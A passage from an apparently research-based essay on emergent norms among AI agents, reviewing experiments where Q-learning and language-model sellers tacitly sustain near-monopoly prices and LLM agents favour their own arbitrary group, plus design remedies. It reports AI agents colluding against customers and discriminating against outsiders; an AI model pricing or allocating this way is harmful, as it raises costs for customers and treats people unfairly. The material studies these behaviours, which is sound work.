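The high prices largely meet the test for a norm. Sellers keep to them although the rules allow any price, and a seller that cuts its price triggers a response that lowers its profit. Sellers also keep their prices high because of what their partners do. When Calvano and colleagues matched sellers from different pairs and let them go on learning, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered as the new partners adjusted to each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched sellers that could no longer learn, about 80% of the price increase disappeared. Each pair therefore has its own norm, which a seller cannot take to a new partner.

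High prices affect customers in much the same way whether retaliation or a lack of exploration sustains them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise without threats of punishment, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting.

Both claims in Anastassacos and colleagues' proposal fail in this market. The strong claim, that the norm benefits society, fails because customers lose more than sellers gain. The weak claim, that it does no severe harm to others, holds between the sellers but fails for customers, who at monopoly prices would lose more than half of what they gain from the market under competition. Customers are not agents in the game, but they are part of society, and people who let software shop for them will be represented by agents too.

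### From hundreds of thousands of rounds to 300

Critics have questioned whether such sellers could exist outside a simulation. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take several years even if each round lasted a few minutes. The researchers reply that prices began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software before using it. Rematched sellers settled in less than a tenth of the original time, although at a somewhat lower profit gain. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also objects that there is no evidence of firms widely using Q-learning to set prices.

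Neither objection applies to language models, because they need no training in the market and firms already use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They prompted each seller to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. In each round, sellers saw the previous 100 rounds and could leave themselves notes.

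Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated that profit was the main goal. The profit gain was about 55% when the prompt instead included a note that a lower price usually sells more. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%, so the more capable model still charged high prices but made less profit than GPT-4.

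The sellers' notes sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a seller's notes with one such warning. The seller's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A note recommending undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. The sellers' actual retaliation was mild. With the first prompt, a seller responded to a rival's 10-cent price cut by lowering its own price about 1 cent in the next round. Warnings about price wars may therefore have done more to keep prices high than actual retaliation did.

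Real competitors are rarely as alike as these sellers. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learner | 2–8% |
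| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually helped customers, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

The way a firm connects a language model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, a setting where most standard learning methods end up close to the competitive price. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When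 the two sellers used different set-ups, one sometimes kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. The result fits the simulations, though it does not show what the stations' software had learned.

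### Favouring one's own group

Unlike customers and sellers, who have different roles, outsiders and insiders may differ only in name. Chen studied this case by placing eight language-model agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, the agents divided points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, and each kept a log of the divisions that involved it. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points between one candidate from each group. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group's candidate minus the points it gave the other candidate.

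Earlier studies of this kind had agents give away points they could not keep. Under that rule, the group label alone produced strong favouritism in 12 of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median effect of the label in these models fell from about 6 points to about 2. What agents had seen during the ten rounds then mattered more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 models. Most models extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label.

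Chen replaced the logs with scripted ones to find out what agents had learned from those rounds. The table shows how much four of the models favoured their own group. A negative figure means the agent favoured the other group.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone divides evenly | Own group favours the other | Groups favour themselves, but the insider was stingy and the outsider generous |
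|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when this meant favouring the other side. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, as it copied generosity towards outsiders much more than favouritism towards insiders. When nobody scripted the history, GPT-6 Astra divided points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but only because it was following the even divisions with which it started. A short test might therefore have wrongly suggested that it was reliably fair.

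In the last column, the individuals' records conflict with their groups' behaviour. The 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, but the four smallest still favoured the insider.

This is direct evidence for the third condition of the test for a norm, because the same models behaved differently after seeing different groups. The results provide no such evidence for the fourth condition. Agents did not punish members who left for another group, and nothing suggests that they would punish a member for treating outsiders fairly. Favouritism here is therefore closer to a convention than a norm.

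### When agents can avoid outsiders

Chen's agents divided points but did not choose partners. Where agents do choose, one that gives less to strangers with the wrong label will probably also pick them less often. Those left out would play fewer games, as unpopular agents did in the 2020 experiment. A good record can outweigh a label, at least with stronger models, but an excluded agent has few opportunities to build a good record. The two groups would then rarely interact, much like the two that formed in Anastassacos and colleagues' earlier experiment on conventions.

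Hiding group labels is not enough to prevent favouritism, because agents remember which names belong to which group. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. But new names also erase the individual reputations that agents need to avoid defectors. Publishing individual records would protect outsiders who have already dealt with the group, but not those who are new to it.

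### Limiting what sellers can see

In the earlier cases, a designer could usually encourage cooperation by giving agents a better record of each other's behaviour. To protect customers from cooperating sellers, the designer has to limit that record instead. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, restricting one seller's access to its rival's past prices reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. A designer therefore needs to know whom cooperation would harm before supporting it.

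Prices are hard to hide from competitors when customers have to see them. Calvano and colleagues point out that sellers on Amazon can look up current and past prices with a simple query. A designer may have more success hiding information that customers do not need. Keppo and colleagues relate their result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which concerned competitors sharing information.

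A designer could also disrupt high prices by changing which sellers compete with each other, but would have to keep changing the pairs. In a test by Calvano and colleagues, rematched sellers soon learned to charge high prices again. In another of their tests, where one seller entered and left the market at random, the average profit gain fell to just under 60%.

### Exit

Customers in these markets can already choose not to buy. At monopoly prices, 27 in 100 buy nothing, which discourages sellers from charging even more. But switching sellers doesn't help when both charge the same price. Customers need a seller outside the arrangement, and the evidence that more sellers help is mixed. With Q-learners, the average profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. With language models, prices were highest with three sellers and close to competitive with five.

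Outsiders might also protect themselves by joining the favoured group, but when Chen let agents move freely between three groups of unequal wealth, they rarely did so on 14 of the 15 models. No agent moved on eight of those models, and at most 10% did on the other six. Their usual reason for staying was that their own group had treated them well. When Chen scripted a move, agents on 14 of the models went on to favour strangers from their new group over strangers from the old one. Free movement could therefore spread favouritism to new members without reducing it. Moving may also do little for the newcomer, because the stronger models gave newcomers about 1 point and established members about 9.

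### Sanctions

A platform can penalise high prices on customers' behalf by making expensive products harder to find. Keppo and colleagues list several such proposals, including one that displays cheaper sellers more prominently, but note that these target Q-learning sellers rather than language models.

In the two-price example, suppose the platform shows only the cheaper product, or both if the prices are equal. A seller that undercuts its rival then earns 42.2 instead of 36.8. Without the rule, two sellers that respond to any price cut by charging 1.47 forever can sustain the high price if they value the next round at more than about 21% of the present one. The rule raises this threshold to about 42%. Calvano and colleagues' sellers valued the next round at 95% of the present one, so high prices would still be an equilibrium, though the larger reward for undercutting might make that equilibrium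 harder to learn.

The platform may also not want to protect customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents.

A competition authority could impose sanctions instead, but antitrust law usually targets explicit agreements, and these sellers make none. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the pricing software and test it in a simulated market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show that forcing one price cut and watching the response would not be a sufficient test. Testing would also require access to the internals of each firm's agent, which environment design was supposed to make unnecessary.

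### Voice

None of these pricing experiments let customers complain to the sellers. A selfish seller would have a reason to lower its price after a complaint only if the complaint affected sales or led to a penalty, so letting customers complain probably has to be combined with one of the other protections.

Chen's experiments suggest that protests from within a group can be effective. In one, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. On 14 of the 15 models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group then restored the agent's stated attachment to the group more than an apology or the return of its points did. However, the experiment did not test a reprimand for mistreating an outsider.

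The scripted histories offer better evidence about protecting outsiders. When agents had seen everyone divide points evenly, favouritism was at most 1.6 points on every model. A designer could try to produce such a history by controlling how a group's first members treat outsiders. Anastassacos, García and colleagues did something similar for cooperation by adding a few fixed agents. But everyone in Chen's scripts was fair from the start, and it is unclear how many fair agents a group would need if the others had already learned to favour their own group.
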